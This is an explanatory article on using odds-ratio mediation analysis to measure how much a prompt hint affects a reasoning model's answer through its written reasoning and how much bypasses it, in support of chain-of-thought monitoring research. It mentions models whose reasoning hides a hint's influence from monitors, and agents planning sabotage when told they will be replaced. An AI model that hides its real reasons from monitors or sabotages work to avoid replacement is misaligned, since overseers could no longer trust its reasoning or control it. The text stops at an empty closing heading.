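# Separating the effect of a prompt that runs through a language model's reasoning from the effect that does not, using odds ratios

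## What the method tries to separate, and the terms it uses

Mediation analysis divides the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. VanderWeele's *Mediation Analysis* (2016) gives a typical example from medicine. Patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy in a randomised trial had fewer depressive symptoms three months later, but they were also more likely to be taking antidepressants. If the therapy had worked only by leading people to take antidepressants, a cheaper programme that promoted the drugs would have worked as well.

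A language model that reasons in writing before it answers poses the same kind of problem. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The hints all pointed to wrong answers. They collected cases in which the model reasoned at some length, never mentioned the professor, and then gave the hinted answer, on questions where the hint had made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely.

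So the hint had an effect, but we cannot tell how from the transcript alone. The hint may have biased the reasoning, so that the model recalled facts favourable to B and passed over others, which then led it to answer B. Or the reasoning may have made little difference, and the model would have answered B after almost any text. Probably both happened to some degree, and mediation analysis estimates how much each contributed to the effect.

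The shares matter to evaluators because many of them read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works only to the extent that the things that change the model's behaviour pass through the text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a failure in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never acknowledges the hint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that the central claims of 217 depend on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The shares also matter for remedies, because a filter that catches and rewrites bad reasoning can stop only an influence that runs through the reasoning.

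### Two paths from prompt to answer

The terms come from epidemiology. The *exposure*, X, is the change in the prompt, with X = 1 when the prompt contains the professor's hint and X = 0 otherwise. The *mediator*, M, is a feature of the written reasoning through which the exposure may act. For example, M = 1 when the reasoning argues for B and M = 0 otherwise. The *outcome*, Y, is the behaviour being evaluated, with Y = 1 when the final answer is B.

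```
X (hint in prompt) ----> M (reasoning argues for B) ----> Y (answer is B)
        |                                                     ^
        +-----------------------------------------------------+
```

The upper route is the indirect path and the lower one is the direct path. A language model has a direct path because the whole prompt stays in its context while it writes the answer, and the attention mechanism lets the answer draw on the prompt as well as on the reasoning. Jia and colleagues treat this link from prompt to answer as the most direct form of the shortcut, and one of their training methods blocks it.

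"Direct" means only "not through M", so a direct effect can still pass through the reasoning. In the diagrams that Jia and colleagues and others draw, the mediator is the entire text of the reasoning, whereas a yes-or-no mediator records only one feature of that text. Suppose the hint makes the reasoning shorter or more confident without making it argue for B, and the model answers B because of that change. The hint's influence passed through the reasoning, but the analysis counts it as direct.

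### Odds, odds ratios and logistic regression

Suppose the model answers B with *probability* 0.20 without the hint (20 of 100 runs) and 0.50 with it (50 of 100 runs). The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1−p), so the odds of B are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 without the hint and 0.50/0.50 = 1 with it. The *odds ratio* is the odds with the hint divided by the odds without it, 1/0.25 = 4, which means the hint multiplies the odds of B by four.

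A rise in probability from 0.20 to 0.50 gives an odds ratio of 4, although the probability is only two and a half times as high. The two ratios are close when the outcome is unlikely. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the probability and gives an odds ratio of 2.02. Some standard mediation formulas rely on this approximation and give wrong results when the outcome is common.

*Logistic regression* is a model for yes-or-no outcomes that writes the logarithm of the odds as a sum of terms. For the numbers above the fitted equation is

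log(odds of B) = −1.39 + 1.39·X

With X = 0 the odds are e^(−1.39), or 0.25, and with X = 1 they are e^0, or 1. Raising e to the power of the coefficient on X gives the odds ratio of 4. When M is added to the right-hand side, the coefficient on X measures the effect of the hint among runs whose reasoning had the same value of M.

The effect of the hint with the reasoning held fixed can differ between the two values of M. The professor's opinion has little effect on a model whose reasoning has already settled on B, but it may strongly affect one whose reasoning ended undecided. Suppose the hint multiplies the odds of B by 2 when the reasoning argues for B and by 6 when it does not. This is an *interaction*, and the regression expresses it with a product term, X·M, whose coefficient here is log(2/6), or −1.10. The effect then has no single value, so an analyst must choose the value of M at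 which to hold the reasoning.

### The answer under one prompt with the reasoning of another

The causal approach uses *counterfactual outcomes*, which are outcomes that would have followed under conditions that may never have occurred. Here, a counterfactual outcome is the answer the model would give with prompt x and the reasoning that prompt x* would have produced. Pairing each of two prompts with the reasoning from each gives four such outcomes. *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator* (Rijnhart, Valente and colleagues, 2021) defines all the effects in terms of these four.

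| | Reasoning as it would be without the hint | Reasoning as it would be with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | an ordinary run | a mixed case |
| **Prompt with the hint** | a mixed case | an ordinary run |

Moving down a column changes the prompt but keeps the reasoning fixed, which gives a *natural direct effect*. Moving along a row changes the reasoning but keeps the prompt fixed, which gives a *natural indirect effect*. Moving from the top left cell to the bottom right takes one move of each kind, and when there is an interaction, the order of the moves can change how the overall effect is split between direct and indirect. Each effect therefore has a "pure" version, which holds the other path at its state without the exposure, and a "total" version, which holds it at its state with the exposure.

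The word "natural" distinguishes this effect from a *controlled* direct effect, for which the evaluator sets the mediator to one chosen value in every run. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) shows the difference with a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he is given a certain drug, which works on him only if he has taken aspirin. If he gets the drug but his aspirin stays at its untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If he has to take aspirin whether or not he gets the drug, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. A language model could behave the same way if it argued for B only when the prompt had the hint, and followed the hint only after arguing for B. An evaluator who forced the reasoning to argue for B would then find a direct effect of the hint that is absent when the unhinted reasoning stays in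 place.

The mixed cases mostly can't be observed in patients because, as Pearl notes, learning how much aspirin to hold fixed would require observing the same person both treated and untreated. With a language model, however, an evaluator can generate reasoning under one prompt, paste it after the other prompt, and record the answer, as many times as the budget allows. Macar and colleagues did this by taking reasoning generated with the professor's hint and pasting it after a prompt from which they had deleted the hint.

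### Where the method comes from

In the early 1990s, the usual way to estimate a direct effect was to adjust for the intermediate variable and treat the remaining effect of the exposure as direct. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that this estimate can be biased even when the exposure is randomised, including in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. Much the same problem arises with language models. An evaluator can assign hints at random, but the model produces its own reasoning, and other factors that make it reason towards B may also make it answer B.

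Pearl defined the indirect effect in a way that also works for nonlinear models. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect path, but there is no variable to hold fixed that would block the direct path. His solution was to withhold the treatment but give the patient as much aspirin, the mediator in his example, as the patient would have taken under treatment. Pearl also pointed out that the law already used the direct effect in discrimination cases, where a court had asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

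Both of these works were general, and the odds-ratio form came later. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt defined natural effects as odds ratios in 2010 and derived formulas for a yes-or-no outcome with a continuous mediator. Valeri and VanderWeele (2013), in *Mediation analysis allowing for exposure-mediator interactions and causal interpretation*, extended the approach to yes-or-no mediators, kept the interaction term, and supplied software. On the odds-ratio scale, the direct and indirect effects multiply to give the total effect, whereas effects measured as differences in probability add. These formulas assume a rare outcome. Doretti, Raggi and Stanghellini (2018), in *Exact parametric causal mediation analysis for a binary outcome*, derived a version without that assumption for a yes-or-no mediator and outcome. Even in the fields where these methods were developed, Rijnhart and colleagues report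 that few applied researchers use the causal methods when the outcome is yes-or-no, and they suspect that the technical literature puts researchers off.

Researchers who study language models have used the idea in other forms. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) treats the reasoning as the mediator in a study of twelve models. The exposure is a change in the question itself (in one example, the god Vulcan becomes Neptune), and effects are measured as differences in accuracy. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a hint from a "Stanford professor" and computes natural direct and indirect effects as differences in the probability of the hinted answer. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) applies Pearl's direct effect to AI agents. It measures the direct effect by changing one action while holding every later action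 to what it was in the original run, and counts the rest of the total effect as mediated. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) places instruction, reasoning and answer in a causal graph and tests the links by intervention.

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replace the model's internal states at the positions of the reasoning text and compare the resulting loss in performance with the loss from matched replacements elsewhere. In some settings they find almost no influence specific to the reasoning, although the text reads plausibly.

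None of these works fits a pair of logistic regressions and reports natural effects as odds ratios. Applying this method to reasoning models is a proposal assembled from the statistical literature, and it appears to have no published test yet. Its appeal is mostly practical, because evaluators often have many saved transcripts with yes-or-no labels but no way to insert reasoning into the model, and logistic regression can work with such data. However, the method requires assumptions that a direct experiment on the reasoning would partly avoid.

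### Mentioning, mediating and describing

"Faithful" can mean several things when applied to written reasoning, and mediation analysis is relevant to only one of them.

Researchers often want to know whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A reader, or a second model acting as a judge, can check the transcript for this. The rate varies a great deal between models. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on two models from early 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an inserted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Jia and colleagues looked only at questions where a hint had changed the answer, and found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%.

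Mediation analysis addresses whether the reasoning affects the answer, which is a separate question from whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava observe that a model can mention the hint in a closing check although the hint played no part in its reasoning. They also report evidence that the hint can influence reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning": the hint biases a long series of small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and reconsider, and no single sentence reveals its influence.

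Reading the reasoning cannot establish whether it has this effect. Jia and colleagues use "necessity" to mean that the answer depends causally on the reasoning, and they point out that establishing it requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. A regression on saved transcripts can replace that experiment only if nothing unmeasured influences both the reasoning and the answer, which is a strong assumption.

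A separate question is whether the reasoning describes the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for this: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Mediation analysis bears on the first two requirements but hardly on the others. Their example is the sum 36 + 59. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. If it had written out that schoolbook method before answering, and changing a digit in the text changed the result, the text would mediate the answer but still leave out part of how the model added.

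Work on description therefore needs evidence from inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how a model's internal states develop with how its visible text develops. But internal evidence does not settle mediation either. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict whether a model would use a hint before it had written any reasoning. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal states as input, and the probes did as well as a monitor that reads the whole text. The reasoning could still affect the answer, because a model already disposed to follow the professor may write an argument for B and then act on it. In that case, a different argument in the same place would have produced a different answer.

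## Choosing and coding the prompt change, the reasoning and the behaviour

Before fitting a regression, an evaluator has to code an edit to the prompt, a feature of the reasoning and a behaviour as yes-or-no variables. The reasoning is the hardest to code, because a long text has to be reduced to a single 0 or 1, and each way of doing this measures something different.

### The prompt change

The exposure should be the smallest edit that introduces the influence under study. It might be a one-sentence hint, a line telling an AI agent that another system will soon replace it, or the candidate's name on an otherwise identical résumé. The evaluator runs the same questions with and without the edit, or randomly decides whether each run includes it, so that neither group of runs gets the harder questions.

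Zaman and Srivastava use the bare question as the control for a question with a hint in front of it, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) does much the same with six kinds of hint. But any added sentence makes the prompt longer, and a sentence about a professor may make the model treat the question as an exam. A matched control would isolate the professor's endorsement of B by putting a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place, such as "A professor wrote this question." No sentence is perfectly neutral, so two or three are worth trying.

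The way the hinted option is chosen can make an odds ratio undefined. Zaman and Srivastava drew it at random from the options the model had not chosen without the hint. This works for their measure, which is a probability. But if an evaluator with a yes-or-no outcome reused those unhinted runs as the control group, no run would have Y = 1, so the odds without the hint would be zero and the odds ratio would be undefined. Young drew the hinted option from the three wrong options regardless of the model's answer, so the model could still choose it without the hint.

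Different wordings are best treated as different exposures. In Young's experiments, twelve models switched to the target most often when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, and least often when the only change was to reorder the options to put the target first. An analysis that pooled all six hints as X = 1 would estimate an effect that depends on how many of each it included.

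### Four codings of one transcript

Suppose a prompt contains the professor's hint for B. The model's reasoning first favours C, then lists two facts that support B, and ends with a decision to answer B and leave the remaining doubts out of the explanation. The reasoning never mentions the professor. Four reasonable codings of the mediator give different values for this transcript.

| M = 1 if the reasoning... | Value here | What the indirect effect would measure |
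|---|---|---|
| mentions the hint | 0 | influence that passes through open acknowledgement |
| argues for the hinted option | 1 | influence that passes through a biased argument |
| states a plan to misbehave | 1, if hiding doubts counts | influence that passes through a plan a monitor could read |
| has reached B as a provisional answer by the halfway point | 0 | influence that has settled the answer by then |

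The coding of *mentions the hint* depends heavily on the definition. Young labelled the same cases in two ways. One method counted any matching phrase, such as "the professor said", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three judge models. The other asked a single judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 97.3% and the second 53.9%. The coding also depends on which text the evaluator searches. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the answers shown to the user.

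If M records whether the reasoning mentions the hint, M = 1 never occurs when X = 0, because a model can't mention a hint it never received. No runs then show how the model would answer the plain question after such reasoning, so the analyst can't estimate the interaction or the pure indirect effect. The analyst can still estimate the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, which need M = 1 cases only from runs with the hint. This coding also counts the hint's influence as direct when the hint changes the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

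The code *argues for the hinted option* captures the biased reasoning and can occur under both prompts, so it is the best default for hint experiments. The evaluator has to define in advance what counts as arguing for the hinted option (for example, giving at least one reason for it and ranking it above the alternatives). The judge should see the reasoning without the prompt, so that knowing about the hint doesn't influence the label.

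*States a plan to misbehave* suits agents, where the evaluator wants to know whether a threat of replacement leads the model to plan sabotage in writing, where a monitor could catch it, and then carry it out. However, a plan that comes before the action in the transcript can still come after the decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues decoded a model's decision to call a tool from its internal states, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing those states towards the other decision changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its reasoning.

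Coding *reaches a provisional answer* requires an experiment on each transcript. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning after every sentence, closed it, and made the model answer immediately. They labelled each point "no guess" if the model's confidence was low, "mid-guess" if it was confident of an answer other than its eventual one, and "final guess" if it was confident of its eventual answer. The confidence threshold was halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of it.

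A mediation study can reuse the cutting procedure but not the labels, because "final guess" is defined by the final answer, which is the outcome. M should indicate whether the forced answer at a fixed point is B, whatever the model answers later. Reading the provisional answer from internal states would take less computation but be riskier. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined 432 moments in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, each just before the text first named an option the model did not finally choose. A trained readout recovered the option about to appear 79% of the time and the final answer only 30%.

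### When the mediator already contains the answer

Reasoning often ends with a line such as "So the answer is B." If M records whether that line appears, the indirect effect is little evidence of how the model reached its answer. Suppose the hint raises the share of runs with the line from 0.20 to 0.50, and the model answers B in 98% of runs with the line and 1% of runs without it, under either prompt. The probability of B then rises from 0.204 to 0.495, an odds ratio of 3.8. All of this effect counts as indirect, and the direct odds ratio is 1. The result would be the same if the answer had been fixed before the model began to write, because the analysis shows only that the answer matches the line before it.

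In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) used worked solutions to school mathematics problems to measure how much the line stating the answer matters. Putting errors into the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only the line stating the answer, the same kind of errors lowered it by 4 points. Garcia also gave models correct reasoning with a wrong answer line at the end. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, one with 14 billion in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%.

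So the largest of these models did not simply copy the line. A regression on ordinary transcripts probably wouldn't reveal this, because the line and the final answer nearly always agree in them, whether the model copies the line or works the answer out again.

A provisional answer taken late in the reasoning has the same defect. Scalena and colleagues found that models usually settle on an answer in one step, well before the reasoning ends. In one test on competition mathematics, they altered a fifth of the numbers after that step, and the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they cut the reasoning off at that step and altered a fifth of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61%. The step came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for one model and 43–68% for another, so a cut at the halfway point could be too late for the first model and too early for the second.

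An evaluator can reduce this problem by coding the reasons rather than the conclusion. This can be done by deleting sentences that state an answer before the judge sees the text, or by using only the early part of the reasoning. The model still had the deleted sentences in its context, however, so "argues for B" can still be a proxy for "says B" if the two always occur together. If the coded reasoning M and the behaviour Y agree in nearly every run under both prompts, the coding probably has this problem.

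### The behaviour

The outcome may be a final answer, an action such as a tool call, or misconduct as graded by a judge. It should be a property of a single run, such as "the answer is B", rather than a comparison between two runs, such as "the model changed its answer".

The outcome, Y, also has to come after the mediator, M. This is easy to ensure when a model reasons once and then answers, but agents alternate between reasoning and acting. A plan written after the first act of sabotage can't have caused it, so the evaluator should take M from the reasoning before a chosen step and Y from the actions at or after that step. For the same reason, an explanation that follows the chosen letter in the user-facing reply should not count towards M.

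Whoever labels the behaviour, Y, should not see the reasoning. If Y is a final answer letter, a short program can extract it. Misconduct is harder to grade. An agent that deletes a log file, for example, could be doing routine cleaning or destroying evidence, and a judge who has read "I'll remove the evidence" in its reasoning is more likely to call the deletion misconduct. The plan then appears to cause misconduct partly because it changed the grade. It is safer to have one judge read only the actions and their results, and another read only the reasoning. Both judges can still make mistakes, and errors in the labels also bias the estimated effects.

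### Many texts under one label

Mediation formulas rely on *consistency*, an assumption that *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* applies to both the mediator (here, the reasoning) and the outcome (the answer). The reasoning observed under a prompt must be the reasoning that prompt would have produced, which is easy to accept for a model. The answer observed with prompt x and mediator value m must be the answer that would have followed if someone had set the prompt to x and the mediator to m.

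When M codes a text, "setting M to 1" can mean many different interventions. An offhand remark in favour of B and a page of detailed argument both count as M = 1, but they may affect the answer very differently. The same problem arises in medicine. In *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials*, Lee, Herbert and colleagues (2019) analysed a rehabilitation programme for ankle fractures, with physical activity, coded low or high, as the mediator. They had to assume that every way of reaching a given activity level had the same effect on leg function, which they conceded was at best approximately true.

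This error can be large. Suppose strong arguments for B lead to B 90% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time, and the prompt affects the answer only through the text. Among unhinted runs with M = 1, 20% of the arguments are strong, so the model answers B in 50% of them. Among hinted runs with M = 1, 80% are strong, so it answers B in 80%. With M held at 1, the odds of B rise from 1 to 4, and the regression gives a direct odds ratio of 4 although there is no direct effect, because M does not record how strong the argument is. The error usually runs in this direction. Lee and colleagues cite work by VanderWeele showing that when a mediator has several versions, the indirect effect tends to look too small and the direct effect too large.

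When a researcher cuts a detailed variable into two groups, the usual estimate can still be interpreted if nothing unmeasured influences both the detailed variable and the outcome. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, showed that it then compares giving people values drawn at random from those observed in one group with giving them values drawn from the other. Their example cuts a loneliness score at 35 in a study of 229 older adults. After adjustment, the lonelier group scored 2.44 points higher on later depressive symptoms. Under that assumption, a trial would find the same difference if it gave each person in one arm a loneliness score drawn at random from those observed above 35, and each person in the other arm a score drawn from the rest.

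Nobody could run that trial, as they point out. With a language model, an evaluator can come close by choosing a saved text with M = 1 at random and pasting it in. But the evaluator must report which prompt produced the saved texts, since arguments written with and without the hint may differ in strength. The effect also depends on the mix of texts the model writes. A new version that writes better arguments could show a larger effect of M even if it responds to any given text exactly as the old one did.

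Features of text also occur together, as *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) stresses. Reasoning that argues for B may also be longer, more confident or quicker to drop the other options. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that the estimated effect of one feature is biased if all the other language in the text is poorly approximated. An evaluator should at least record length and expressed confidence, and check whether the M = 1 texts from the two prompts are similar.

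### When one bit is too little

A single label for the reasoning leaves out how strong an argument is, where it appears in the text and any other way the hint may have had its effect. Coding several yes-or-no features recovers some of this information. For the professor's hint, the features might be whether the model recalls a fact in favour of B in its reasoning, whether it dismisses the strongest rival answer, and whether it goes back to check.

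It is safer to treat the features together as one mediator with several values, and report a single indirect effect for the set, than to analyse each feature separately and add up the indirect effects. Adding them up generally requires that the features don't affect one another. In reasoning they do, since a recalled fact can lead the model to dismiss a rival a few sentences later. Three yes-or-no features make eight patterns, or sixteen combinations with the two prompts, and some will contain few runs. A single yes-or-no feature is enough when the evaluator has a narrow question, such as whether a monitor that looks for stated plans would have detected the influence.

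### Reasoning in a fixed format

Another option is to make the model reason in a form that is easy to code. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which a known rule turns an intermediate structure into a decision. In a chemistry-grading task, the model marks six to eight statements about a student's answer as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. The intermediate structures in the other three tasks are yes-or-no questions for checking a claim, a formal query over a table, and a line-by-line record of a program's variables.

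The researchers tested twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Each model first produced a structure and a decision. The researchers then edited the structure, introducing an error if it was right and correcting it if it was wrong. They put the edited structure back at the start of the model's reply and had the model complete only the decision. In one case, a model marked seven statements true and gave a grade of 7. When they changed one of these marks to false, the model gave a 6, as the rule required.

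The decision often did not follow the edit. The researchers compared how often a decision matched the model's own structure with how often it matched both before and after the edit. The second rate was lower by roughly 20 percentage points on average on three of the four tasks, and by about 7 on the table task. The largest drop, from 74% to 16%, was for the largest model on the programming task. That model could probably work out the program's output from the code, which was still in the prompt, without relying much on its own record.

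Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Differences in question difficulty may explain some of this gap, because a correction is only possible when the model got the structure wrong, so the two kinds of edit apply to different questions.

Somov and colleagues also tried three remedies:

- **Stronger instructions** had mixed results. Telling an 8-billion-parameter model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised the share of decisions that matched both times from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in claim checking.
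- **Training on examples that followed the edited structure** raised the same model's share to 73% in grading. In claim checking it stayed near 30%, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92%.
- **A tool that applied the rule** nearly removed the drop in most settings.

They conclude from the tool result that much of the failure came from difficulty applying the rule, although for the programming task they blame models that bypassed the record. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and blocks the direct path. Its output depends only on what the model copies into the call. In claim checking, some models may also have applied a different rule, because the instructions told them to base the verdict on the checklist without spelling out the rule.

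These experiments changed the structure and kept the input fixed, so they show how far a checklist controls a grade, but not how much of a prompt's effect runs through the checklist. An evaluator could add the missing exposure by telling the model in half the runs that the student is top of the class. M would record whether the model marks a particular statement true, and Y whether the grade is at least 7. "Marked true" has a fixed wording, so almost no consistency problem remains. The rule is also known, so even in a single transcript, a grade that differs from the count shows that something other than the checklist affected it.

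The findings are limited to reasoning in the form of a checklist. Somov and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of the Qwen 3 models, and a model may use a checklist it has filled in differently from several pages of its own free-form text.

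## Defining direct and indirect effects as odds ratios

Coding the prompt change, the reasoning and the behaviour as yes or no sorts the runs into eight groups, and the method needs only the number of runs in each. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times without the professor's hint and 1,000 times with it, and records whether the reasoning argues for B and whether the answer is B.

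| Prompt | Reasoning | Runs | Answers of B | Share answering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | argues for B | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| No hint | does not | 900 | 45 | 0.05 |
| Hint | argues for B | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| Hint | does not | 600 | 120 | 0.20 |

The hint raises the number of B answers from 125 to 480 in 1,000. The indirect effect arises because reasoning that supports B is four times as common with the hint. The hint also makes the model answer B more often whether or not the reasoning supports B, and this is the direct effect.

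### The four probabilities and the mediation formula

Y(x, M(x*)) denotes the counterfactual answer with prompt x and the reasoning from prompt x*. Two of the four probabilities can be computed directly from the counts. P(Y(0, M(0)) = 1) is 0.125, from ordinary runs without the hint, and P(Y(1, M(1)) = 1) is 0.48, from ordinary runs with it. The other two, P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) and P(Y(0, M(1)) = 1), combine one prompt with the reasoning from the other.

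Pearl's *mediation formula* calculates the mixed cases from ordinary runs. Caubet, L'Espérance and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical evaluation of approximate and exact regression-based causal mediation approaches*, give the version for a yes-or-no mediator. Without covariates it is

P(Y(x, M(x*)) = 1) = P(Y=1 | X=x, M=1) × P(M=1 | X=x*) + P(Y=1 | X=x, M=0) × P(M=0 | X=x*)

The runs with prompt x show how often the model answers B after each kind of reasoning, and the runs with prompt x* show how common each kind of reasoning is. For the hinted prompt with unhinted reasoning, the formula gives

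0.90 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.27

and for the unhinted prompt with hinted reasoning,

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.35

Each cell of the next table shows the probability of B and then the odds.

| | Reasoning as it would be without the hint | Reasoning as it would be with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 0.125 (odds 0.1429) | 0.35 (odds 0.5385) |
| **Prompt with the hint** | 0.27 (odds 0.3699) | 0.48 (odds 0.9231) |

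### What the formula assumes

Pearl derives the formula by grouping the runs by the label their reasoning would have had under prompt x*. Among runs whose label would have been m, the mixed case is prompt x with label m. Pearl then makes two substitutions.

It first uses the chance of B with prompt x and label m among all runs, instead of only among runs whose label would have been m. This is valid if the label a run would have had under one prompt is independent of how that run would answer under the other prompt with its label fixed. Next, it uses the frequency of B among runs that happened to have prompt x and label m, instead of the frequency if someone had set that prompt and label. This is valid if the runs that happened to have that label would have answered like any others given the same label.

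Rijnhart and colleagues list four conditions for a causal interpretation. Assigning the hint at random satisfies two of them, because nothing can then influence both whether a run has the hint and how the model reasons or answers. Randomisation does not guarantee the other two, which are that nothing unmeasured influences both the reasoning and the answer, and that the hint does not affect anything that influences both. For example, if the hint makes the model more confident from its first sentence, and confidence affects both whether it argues for B and whether it answers B, the last condition fails even if the evaluator has measured confidence.

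If the conditions fail, 0.125, 0.48 and the total effect remain valid, because they rely only on randomisation. But 0.27 and 0.35 become weighted averages with no causal meaning, and every natural direct or indirect effect depends on one of them. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) calls a quantity such as Y(1, M(0)) "cross-world" because no real-world experiment can observe it. With a language model, however, we could test 0.27 by pasting unhinted reasoning after the hinted prompt.

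### The odds ratios

Doretti and colleagues define the effects as odds ratios. Let O(x, x*) be the odds that Y(x, M(x*)) = 1. The controlled direct effects fix the label instead, so they don't involve the four cells.

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct, M = 0 | odds with the hint ÷ odds without it, when no reasoning argues for B | 0.25 / 0.0526 = 4.75 |
| Controlled direct, M = 1 | the same, when all reasoning argues for B | 9 / 4 = 2.25 |
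| Pure direct | O(1,0) / O(0,0) | 2.59 |
| Total direct | O(1,1) / O(0,1) | 1.71 |
| Pure indirect | O(0,1) / O(0,0) | 3.77 |
| Total indirect | O(1,1) / O(1,0) | 2.50 |
| Total effect | O(1,1) / O(0,0) | 6.46 |

The pure direct effect of 2.59 means that adding the hint while leaving the reasoning as it would have been without it multiplies the odds of B by 2.59. If the reasoning then changes to what the hint would have produced, the odds rise by a further factor of 2.50, which is the total indirect effect. Together they give the total effect:

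O(1,1)/O(0,0) = [O(1,0)/O(0,0)] × [O(1,1)/O(1,0)], or 6.46 = 2.59 × 2.50

Changing the reasoning first and the prompt second gives the other split:

O(1,1)/O(0,0) = [O(1,1)/O(0,1)] × [O(0,1)/O(0,0)], or 6.46 = 1.71 × 3.77

Apart from rounding, the products always match, because the odds of the mixed case cancel. They would cancel even if the figure for the mixed case were badly wrong, so an evaluator who gets the right product has checked only the arithmetic, not the assumptions.

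### Why the two splits differ

The splits differ partly because the hint and the reasoning interact. The hint raises the probability of B by 15 percentage points (from 0.05 to 0.20) when the reasoning does not argue for B, but by only 10 points (from 0.80 to 0.90) when it does. Pearl showed that the natural direct effect, measured as a difference, is a weighted average of these controlled effects. With the unhinted reasoning, 90% of runs get the larger effect and 10% the smaller, so the average is 14.5 points. With the hinted reasoning, only 60% get the larger effect, so the average is 13 points.

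The indirect effect works the same way. The hint raises the share of reasoning that argues for B by 30 points. Arguing for B raises the probability of answering B by 75 points without the hint, which gives an indirect effect of 22.5 points, and by 70 points with the hint, which gives 21.

These gaps are small, but the odds ratios for the direct effect, 2.59 and 1.71, are far apart. The total direct effect is smaller than both controlled direct effects, 4.75 and 2.25, so it cannot be a weighted average of them. This happens because pooling runs that have very different chances of answering B usually pulls the odds ratio towards 1. Statisticians call this *non-collapsibility*. Rijnhart and colleagues warn that estimating the indirect effect by comparing the coefficient on X before and after adding M to a logistic regression can therefore show an indirect effect where there is none.

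Non-collapsibility can make the two splits differ even without an interaction in the logistic regression. Suppose the hint multiplied the odds of B by 3 after either kind of reasoning, and everything else in the example stayed the same. The pure direct effect would be 1.92 and the total direct effect 1.53. Rijnhart and colleagues give formulas in which the two direct effects are equal when there is no interaction, but those formulas assume a rare outcome.

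The two ways of splitting the total effect sometimes give nearly the same result. Rijnhart and colleagues analyse a school programme against smoking, with the intention to smoke as the mediator and smoking a month later as the outcome. In the control group, 63 of 371 pupils intended to smoke. Of these, 40 later smoked, as did 43 of the other 308. In the programme group, 54 of 493 intended to smoke. Of these, 30 later smoked, as did 43 of the other 439. Applying the mediation formula to these counts gives a total odds ratio of 0.60, which splits into a direct effect of 0.74 and an indirect effect of 0.82 in one order, and 0.72 and 0.83 in the other. (Rijnhart and colleagues use the rare-outcome formulas, so their published estimates differ somewhat.) The splits are similar because the programme lowered the share of pupils who intended to smoke by only six percentage points, so the two direct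 effects average over almost the same mix of pupils.

### Choosing between the splits

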